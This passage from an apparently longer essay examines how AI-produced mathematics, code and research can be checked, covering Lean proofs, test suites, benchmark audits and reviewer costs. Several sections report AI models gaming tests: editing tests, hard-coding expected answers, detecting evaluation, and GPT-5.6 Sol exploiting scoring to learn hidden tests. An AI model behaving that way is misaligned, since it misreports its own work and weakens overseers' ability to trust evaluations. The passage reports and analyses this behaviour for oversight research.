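Mathematics has moved faster. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal model. The tokens (units of text) needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's prices, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it.

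On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain problems.

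Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation. If each family has one main result, around 156 of the 372 are formalised, and readers have to check the other 200 or more in the traditional way. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

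OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

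Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, were changed, but this is not a reliable estimate of the error rate because few people could have read much of the collection in a day. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would be found. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

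The formalised results raise a different problem, because the Lean proof may differ from the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains how this happens. A developer gives an AI a correctly formalised theorem and a written proof of it, and asks it to write the proof in Lean. The AI revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the attempt proves the theorem, but nothing in the process checks whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

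They demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but their "proof" wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, while that product equals −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

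Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code give different versions of a bound and prove them by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

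How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. A reader who needs only the theorem can rely on the kernel, provided the statement is right, but one who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in her own work has no formal proof of it and must check the written one. Bastounis and colleagues called comparing the two versions by hand "delicate and highly time consuming", although GPT-6 Astra pointed out the discrepancy in less than four minutes once they had directed it to the right lemma.

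They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't show how often a good one would make mistakes on ordinary papers.

### True statements that nobody needs

A kernel also does not help people decide which theorems deserve attention. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a machine-verified equation that combines the gamma function, the golden ratio, the Riemann zeta function and Euler's identity, but simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2.

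They turn the observation into a theorem. Let F be the set of all formally valid statements and H the subset that mathematicians would value. A generator can use a perfect checker to test whether any statement belongs to F, but it learns about H only from examples, which represent the published literature. The goal is *breadth*, meaning that the generator's output eventually covers every valuable statement it has not yet seen. By the theorem, a perfect checker does not enlarge the class of problems for which breadth is achievable.

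Suppose a mathematician values either theorems about even numbers or theorems about odd numbers, and the generator does not know which. The checker accepts valid theorems of both kinds, so its answers are the same whichever she prefers, and the generator can learn her preference only from her examples. In general, queries to the checker cannot distinguish two candidates for H that lie inside the same F. Breadth then depends on the examples, under a condition that the computer scientist Dana Angluin identified for learning from examples: each candidate must contain some finite set of statements such that no smaller candidate inside it contains all of them.

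The checker is still useful. Li and colleagues prove that a generator with a checker can cover every valuable statement while asserting only valid ones, and that for some collections of candidates no generator can do this without one. The simplest such generator lists everything in F. Its mistakes are trivial statements rather than false ones, and somebody still has to sort through them.

For one family of cases, they calculate how many trivial statements are necessary. Let α be the share of valuable statements that will ever appear in the literature. A generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may produce infinitely many, the limit rises to 1 − α/2. With α = 0.4, these limits are 20% and 80%. About √N trivial statements among the first N are enough, or 1,000 in the first million, so their share of the output can shrink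 toward zero.

These results hold in the limit, with a perfect checker and a fixed set of valuable statements, so they can't be used to predict how much of OpenAI's collection is worth reading or how soon a generator would reach anything important. Their central point still applies in practice, because a Lean certificate does not show whether a theorem is important. It also does not show whether the theorem is new. Scientific American reported that, after the August release, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that no one had made progress on the main result in the problems for at least a decade.

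Reactions to the October manuscripts varied for similar reasons. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of "a new era", according to Infobae. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions. A formal proof saves mathematicians from checking each step of an answer, but they still have to decide whether they wanted the answer.

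### Models that no kernel checks

A kernel checks what follows from definitions. For a claim about the physical world, somebody first has to describe the relevant part mathematically, and the kernel doesn't check whether that description is accurate. The Navier–Stokes result is a theorem about equations that treat a fluid as continuous. Water consists of molecules, so a solution that becomes infinite may only show where the equations stop describing water.

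In physics, confidence in a theory can come from data without a mathematical proof. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical structure. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it. Hindustan Times reports that many physicists find the question of little relevance because the theory's predictions already match real-world data.

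The same gap appears in ordinary software. For the password change, the engineer could ask for a proof that the server's list of sessions contains no entry older than the change. If the formal model left out the phone app's separate record, the proof might be correct even though the customer's old phone stayed logged in. Proving more facts about the same model would never reveal the omission.

Human wishes are even harder to model. The bank's requirement was easy to repair because everyone involved agreed on what a correct withdrawal was. Wentworth would have to work out what he wanted from a fridge before he could say whether a formal statement captured it. The engineer can check the old phone more simply, by changing the password and seeing whether the phone logs out.

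## Running tests: cheap to run, incomplete as evidence

Changing the password and checking whether the old phone logs out is a test. The engineer can turn it into a short program that logs in on two simulated devices, changes the password on one and confirms that the other has lost access. Each run takes a few seconds of computing time, and she can repeat it whenever the product changes. Developers collect such programs into a *test suite*, which they use to approve code and to produce automatic rewards for training coding models.

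When a test suite passes, the reviewer knows that the program gave the expected results on the tested inputs, on the machine that ran them. Unlike a formal proof, a suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Whoever decided the expected results may also have got them wrong.

### How much evidence a pass provides

Suppose a fault shows on a fraction f of the requests that users send, and a tester draws n requests independently and at random from the same mix. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them pass is

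(1 − f)^n

A program that fails one request in a thousand (f = 0.001) has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests (n = 1,000). For small f, the expression is close to e^(−fn), so the tester needs about 3/f tests to bring the chance below 5%. That is 3,000 tests here, and 3 million for a fault that affects one request in a million.

The probability that a program is faulty after passing also depends on how common the fault was to begin with, so it is not the same as the 37%. If 100 of 200 programs have this fault and the others have none, about 137 will pass, and 37 of those (27%) will be faulty.

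Most developers pick at least some test cases by hand, such as an empty list or the last day of February, because faults tend to be more common there. A dozen well-chosen cases can reveal more faults than thousands of random ones, but the formula doesn't apply to them, and nobody can calculate the chance that they miss a fault.

### Code fitted to its tests

The formula also assumes that the code and the tests are independent. Suppose a programmer sees the 1,000 tests first and writes a program that stores their expected answers and returns nonsense for every other input. Then f is close to 1 and the formula gives a practically zero chance of passing, yet the program passes every time.

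This can happen without any plan to cheat. A programmer who keeps revising until the suite passes will stop at the first version that does, even if it still has faults the tests don't catch. If the suite has a thousand tests and she tries ten versions, each with a different fault that shows on one request in a thousand, there is a 99% chance that at least one version passes every test.

Training repeats this kind of revision on a very large scale. *hacktrace* (2026) reports that seven of ten training runs with no penalty for exploiting the tests produced models that scored 90% to 100% on the visible tests but 1.7% on all the tests. With a penalty, seven of ten runs ended in what the paper classes as honest behaviour. Those models wrote much better code, scoring 23% to 45% on all the tests, although they scored only 42% to 55% on the visible ones.

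*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls one form of this visible-test overfitting, where a model writes code specialised to the inputs, names or expected strings in the tests it can see. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a gap between visible and hidden results does not prove that a model has done this, because an honest attempt can also miss a case. It therefore has a monitor inspect each solution for copied test values or hard-coded results. The paper counts confirmed cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any would appear never to cheat.

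The same caution applies to *SpecBench* (2026), which measures the gap between visible and hidden test results on long software projects. For a database, the visible tests cover each type of query operation separately, and the hidden tests combine them as a real user would. The gap grows as tasks get more complex. *SpecBench* calls it a reward hacking gap, but some of it may come from the ordinary difficulty of making separate features work together.

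*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures deliberate exploitation by altering tests to contradict the written task and telling models to follow the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set built from real software repositories, but 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected when it was being tested. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on one set of short problems, and letting it stop and flag the task for a human cut the rate from 54% to 9% on a set from real repositories.

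Newer models also vary widely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested models on impossible versions of short problems and measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. All these figures come from tasks that models cannot complete honestly, and the rate is probably lower in everyday work, where most tasks have a solution.

### Tests that reject correct work

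Audits of SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, have found tests that reject correct work and tests that accept wrong work.

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a fault that programmers repaired in an open-source project. The model receives a description of the fault and the old code, and has to write a repair. To succeed, its repair must pass tests from the original repair, which the model does not see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new, while others check that existing features still work. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10% of these were flawed.

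OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look. The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems:

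- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description did not specify. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a repair that works but uses another name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a repair that dealt with three.
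- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. But even if every problem outside the audit is sound, about 82 problems are flawed, or 16% of the benchmark, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate. A computer can run these tests in minutes, but the original selection took more than 5,000 individual expert reviews, and the audit took at least 828 more.

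Overly strict tests can also reward memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but retracted the advice in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks in the software itself, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's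 overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so any flaws there would add to the total.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those tasks have tests that are too easy, but on others the model must have guessed or remembered information missing from the task. Others had noticed problems before OpenAI published its audit. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

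OpenAI says the problem arose because the original programmers wrote their tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, and never meant them to judge other people's solutions. An overseer who reuses a project's existing tests to judge an AI's work has the same problem.

### Tests that accept wrong work

An audit that starts from failures will find tests that are too strict but mostly miss tests that are too lax. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro did look for lax tests. Its engineers named poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the review by agents put the share at 4.1%.

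In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 4,487 submissions that had passed. For each one, an AI agent broke the written task into separate requirements and looked for any that the submission might violate. It then wrote a test for the suspected fault and ran it on both the submission and the benchmark's reference solution. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it. A second agent, judging by the written task alone, threw out any test that demanded something the task did not request. Yao and colleagues counted a submission as wrong if it failed any remaining test.

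By this measure, 1,545 of the submissions (34.4%) were wrong.

| Benchmark | Submissions that had passed | Share found wrong | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

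One of the faults was in code for replacing part of a list with new values. The official tests always used a separate list as the source of those values. The submission failed when the source was the same list in reverse, because it overwrote values it still needed. A careful programmer could easily make this mistake, and the tests did not detect it.

DeepSWE was designed to avoid weak tests, so its 43.5% is especially discouraging. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks. All these figures depend on AI agents' judgements of what each task required, and on the reference solutions being correct. The SWE-bench Pro result is much higher than OpenAI's 4.1% or 9.4%, but they don't directly conflict because they count different things. OpenAI counted tasks where poor coverage was the main fault, while Yao and colleagues counted submissions with any confirmed violation, and one untested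 requirement can let many submissions through.

Tests that an agent writes for its own work can be weaker still. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined repairs that coding agents made to speed up software. In 17 of 28 accepted repairs, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Those tests may have helped confirm that nothing else broke, but they gave no evidence of a speed-up. In a group of 30 accepted repairs, nine produced no significant gain or made things worse. An overseer can detect this weakness with little effort by running each new test on the old code, where a test of the repair should fail.

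### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Code can also do what its users asked and still be unwelcome, for instance because it is hard to read or ignores a project's conventions. To find out how often this happens, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests (METR, 2026). The reviewers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each one.

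For comparison, METR included 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection does not show that code is wrong. METR divided the AI's acceptance rate by this 68% to allow for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. Even then, success rates were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, and about half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The reviewers rejected some pull requests for poor style, but others because they broke other code or failed to fix the original fault.

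The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

METR also had maintainers review 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable work. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but its sample consisted of problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. Its engineers also judged whether the tests were fair, not whether they themselves would accept a particular piece of code. METR's 27 problems are also too few to establish the rate.

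METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, estimated how much work remains after the tests pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and thought none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes each to finish, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for an average task. These are rough estimates for an old model, but another 26 minutes would more than double the time needed by a reviewer who has twenty minutes per change.

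### Three results for one model

When a model exploits its tests, anyone who relies on the scores has to decide how to count those attempts. METR faced this decision in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It does not measure how long the model runs.

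METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model exploited the scoring process to learn about a task's hidden tests.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
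|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts were the same. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

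METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. Running the tests again would not have helped much, because the uncertainty was about what a pass meant.

### What better tests cost

Hiding the tests is the obvious response to code that fits them too closely, and it restores the independence that the formula requires as long as the prover cannot find or infer the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding them reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but models also did worse on ordinary tasks, because tests help a programmer understand what to build. Making the tests readable but not editable preserved honest performance but stopped only some of the cheating. An overseer who wants both benefits can write two suites, one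 for the agent to use and one to keep hidden. The second suite takes extra work to write and keep secret, and each time the overseer reports its results to the agent, she reveals something about its contents.

Hiding the tests does not help enforce requirements that no test covers. SWE-bench already hides its tests, and Yao and colleagues still found faults in 29.2% of the passing submissions to SWE-bench Pro.

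Their remedy was to have a model generate new tests for each submission. On three of the benchmarks, a cheaper version of the method cost $4,037 in computing, 84.6% less than the full audit. The full audit must therefore have cost about $26,000, or roughly $9 per submission. At that price, checking the 100,000 daily actions in the earlier example would cost about $900,000 a day.

The reduced audit examines a few submissions to each task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It found 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected, but about half of those it rejected had passed the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions. The method also needs many attempts at the same task, which a company reviewing unrelated code changes does not have. A rival method that writes extra tests in advance, without seeing any submissions, found only 9.9%.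 All these methods relied on a reference solution to confirm that the new tests were right. The engineer with the password change has none, so she or another model would have to work out the correct results from the specification.

Other tools check the tests themselves. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates a task and its tests into Lean and looks for a proof that no program could satisfy both. It missed 8.1% of such conflicts when GPT-5.6 Sol did the translation, while a model that simply read the task and gave a verdict missed 39.8%. This could spare agents from impossible tasks and reviewers from false alarms, but the proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate.

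*Property-based testing* reduces the work of choosing inputs and expected results. The tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates random inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For the bank's withdrawal program, the rule could be that the payment never exceeds the balance, as in the repaired Lean statement. If the program pays whatever the customer requests, and the tool draws balances and requests from the same range, about half of the tests will reveal the error. The bank gets much of the benefit of a formal specification without needing a proof, and running a thousand extra tests takes only computing time.

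The bank still has to state the right rules. A program that never pays anything would satisfy a rule that every payment stay within the balance, so the bank also needs a rule that customers receive the full amount of any request their account can cover. Generating new inputs after the agent has submitted its code prevents the agent from storing the answers. But an agent trying to hide a fault can make the fault arbitrarily rare. If the program overpays only one ten-digit account number, a million tests on random account numbers have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

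## Work that has no cheap check

The overpayment triggered by one account number is hard to find, but once someone finds it, everyone will agree it is a fault. Much of the work people want from AI systems, such as research or policy advice, can't be checked against a rule as clear as "never pay out more than the balance". Five things can make such work hard to check, and extra reviewer hours help with only some of them.

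### Five reasons why a check is expensive

Work can be hard to check because its outcome arrives late. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, points out that even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years. Hiring more reviewers does not shorten a trial. An overseer who has to decide sooner must rely on earlier signs, such as how the drug affects cells in a dish, and these can be misleading.

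The verifier may need rare expertise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts grade AI-written research papers. Each paper needed someone who knew its exact question and could spend days on the review, so the researchers could study only two papers.

Competent verifiers may disagree about the standard. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. (Both figures can hold. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and rejects half of the other's choices, they disagree on 12.5% + 12.5% = 25% of all papers.) More careful reviewing would remove some of this disagreement. The rest comes from different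 views of what makes a paper good, and a third committee would only add another view.

An error may come from many choices combined. If a business plan multiplies ten estimates that are each 5% too high, it overstates the result by 63%, even though no single estimate would worry a reviewer.

The prover may hold evidence that the verifier needs. Suppose a developer's AI writes papers that each have a 5% chance of acceptance at a conference. If the developer submits twenty, there is a 64% chance that at least one is accepted. The developer can then announce the success and not disclose the failures, as Kirgis and colleagues warn. A reader can't learn how many other papers the developer submitted by studying the accepted one, however long she spends on it.

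### A study in which every choice looks reasonable

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that does a research project in the quantitative social sciences. Its instructions state a question and perhaps some sources of data, but leave many decisions open. They also omit rules that a trained researcher would take for granted, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing about the most surprising one.

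Suppose a city asks the agent whether a job-training course raised people's earnings, and that in reality the course had no effect on anyone. The agent has to choose:

- how to measure earnings (hourly, monthly or annually);
- whether to leave out the few highest earners;
- whom to compare the participants with (unsuccessful applicants, neighbours, or similar people in another city);
- whom to study (everyone, or one of eleven groups by age, sex and education).

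This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 12 = 216 possible analyses. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If the agent runs all 216, about 11 on average will look significant by chance alone. Because the analyses share data, these false alarms will tend to occur in clusters, but the average stays the same.

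The agent reports the most striking result, that the course raised the annual earnings of women over 50 compared with unsuccessful applicants, leaving out the highest earners. Each choice has a good reason. Annual figures smooth out seasonal work, a few huge salaries can distort an average, unsuccessful applicants were equally keen to take the course, and older women may face particular barriers to finding work. A reviewer could agree with these reasons, rerun the code and get the same numbers, but the result would still be an artefact of choosing among 216 analyses.

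The same paper, word for word, would have been much better evidence if the agent had planned this one analysis from the start and run no others. The problem can arise even if the agent didn't mean to mislead anyone and didn't run all the analyses. For example, it might find no effect, reconsider its comparison group and try again until something turns up.

The reviewer can deal with this with little work if she plans for it. If she has a complete log, she can count the analyses and set a stricter threshold. For 216 analyses, dividing the 5% threshold by 216 gives about 0.02%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. If she does not trust the log, she can withhold half of the data from the agent and run its chosen analysis once on that half, although with less data she is more likely to miss a real effect. Neither method works for a reader who receives only the finished paper.

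### What a reader of a paper has to do

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) breaks the work of checking a scientific paper into steps. The table applies each step to the job-training study.

| The reader has to | In the job-training study |
|---|---|
| Identify the central claims | Does the course work in general, or only for women over 50? |
| Find the evidence for each claim | The relevant figures may be in an appendix |
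| Recover the assumptions, including unstated ones | Without the course, participants would have earned the same as unsuccessful applicants |
| Check that the evidence supports the claim | Rerun the analysis and find out how many others there were |
| Judge whether the methods suit the question | Did the city select the most promising applicants for the course? |
| Keep track of limitations and contradictions | The text may mention a small sample that the abstract ignores |

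Most of these steps concern *validity*, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. Ma thinks validity often takes more work to check than novelty or significance, because a reviewer who knows the field can get a first impression of those two from the abstract and a figure.

Each reader then has to do the work again. According to Ma, an author has something like a map in mind, connecting each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Writing the paper turns this map into a linear story and loses many of the connections. Every reader who wants to check the argument has to rebuild the map, and readers normally don't pass their versions on. They can't simply rely on the journal or conference either. NeurIPS, for instance, tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line.

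Ma proposes that authors write a *blueprint* of a project, which lists its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and marks which of them support or contradict each other. Suppose fifty readers would each spend six hours on a paper, or 300 hours in total. If the author could write a blueprint in 20 hours and it saved each reader two hours, the total would fall to 220 hours. Ten readers would be enough to save as much time as the author spent. A blueprint would make honest work easier to check, assuming that readers bother to check it. But it contains only what its author puts in, and the agent in the job-training study could leave out the other 215 analyses.

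Longer work also takes more effort to check. Liang models a task as E separate decisions and assumes that verifying it takes at least c × E of human effort, where c depends on how much the verifier trusts the AI. In this model, a better AI lowers c, but doubling the number of decisions still doubles the effort unless a machine can do the checking. The assumption may not hold for an experienced reader who knows which parts she can skip. Skipping parts is risky, though, because even an agent that gets each decision right 99% of the time, independently, has only a 37% chance of making 100 decisions without an error.

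### Two AI research projects and their graders

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research that no program can score. They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on these questions, and they graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

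The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented processors for experiments. They did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

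The agents' main weakness was judgement. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments, so a check for fraud would not have caught what was wrong with the papers.

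A cheaper reviewer, an AI that saw only the finished manuscripts, reviewed successive drafts. It never recommended acceptance and made many of the same criticisms as the human graders. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached equally good verdicts. To find out whether the AI's verdicts were complete as well as sound, Kirgis and colleagues would have had to show it good papers too. The AI also mixed the fatal problems with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

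When GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the project on tables, it made many of the same mistakes, although it found a real dataset. The two rejections look sound, since both graders were confident and both papers broke the conference's page limit. But two research questions are too small a sample to give a success rate for AI research, and newer models may do better. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

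### Credit for an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. According to Anthropic, its scientists had given only high-level direction.

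Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had used Claude extensively in their work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system, and feared that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

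Some parts of this dispute are easier to check than others. Biologists can look for the pattern in the DNA sequences. Finding out what the system does will take laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive suspects that it can edit genes, but nobody has yet shown this. Mestre's records can show what he knew and when. The New York Times, where the Irish Times article first appeared, reviewed his messages and figures, which seemed to confirm that he had used Claude extensively in this research. Another bioengineer, Seth Shipman, said he had been discussing the systems with Mestre for years.

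Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether Claude reached its result independently. Mestre found the resemblance striking, partly because Claude had used data from a 2022 experiment that his group had analysed a year earlier. But he accepted that coincidences happen when people in a field do similar work. To rule out his influence, an investigator would need to examine the agents' full records and Claude's training data, both of which Anthropic holds. The company's report did not include the exact prompts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. That lack of evidence would count for more if outsiders could inspect the records, but the similarity of the two findings does not prove copying either.

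Even full access might not settle who deserves the credit. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, but claims to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group recognised this pattern more than a year ago. Anthropic has a good claim if credit goes to whoever publishes first, but Mestre's appears stronger if it goes to whoever knew first.

### Is alignment research easy to judge?

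Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and some plans for safe AI depend on AI systems doing much of this research. Leike argued for such a plan in the talk where he compared buying a smartphone with building one. He thinks some alignment problems may have no solution simple enough for people to find in the time available, so he proposes training AI to look for solutions. He expects this to work because he believes alignment research, like academic research in general, is easier to evaluate than to produce.

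He expects people to evaluate it with the help of an AI assistant. In his scheme, they first train the assistant on tasks they can judge reliably themselves. It then helps them judge harder tasks, which they use to train a better assistant, and so on. As with software, the assistant would look for flaws and people would confirm the ones it reported. If it is good enough at finding them, the first step would already give people alignment research free of any flaws they could recognise once they were pointed out.

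Leike acknowledges that training may reward an AI for proposals that look good to people but contain a fundamental flaw they cannot find. He also considers it a core difficulty that people may not know which tasks they can trust their assistant with. He is hopeful because human researchers would be in trouble too if alignment research were not easier to evaluate than to produce. They could convince a colleague of a good idea only if she could just as easily have thought of it herself, so the field would have to wait for everyone to have the same ideas.

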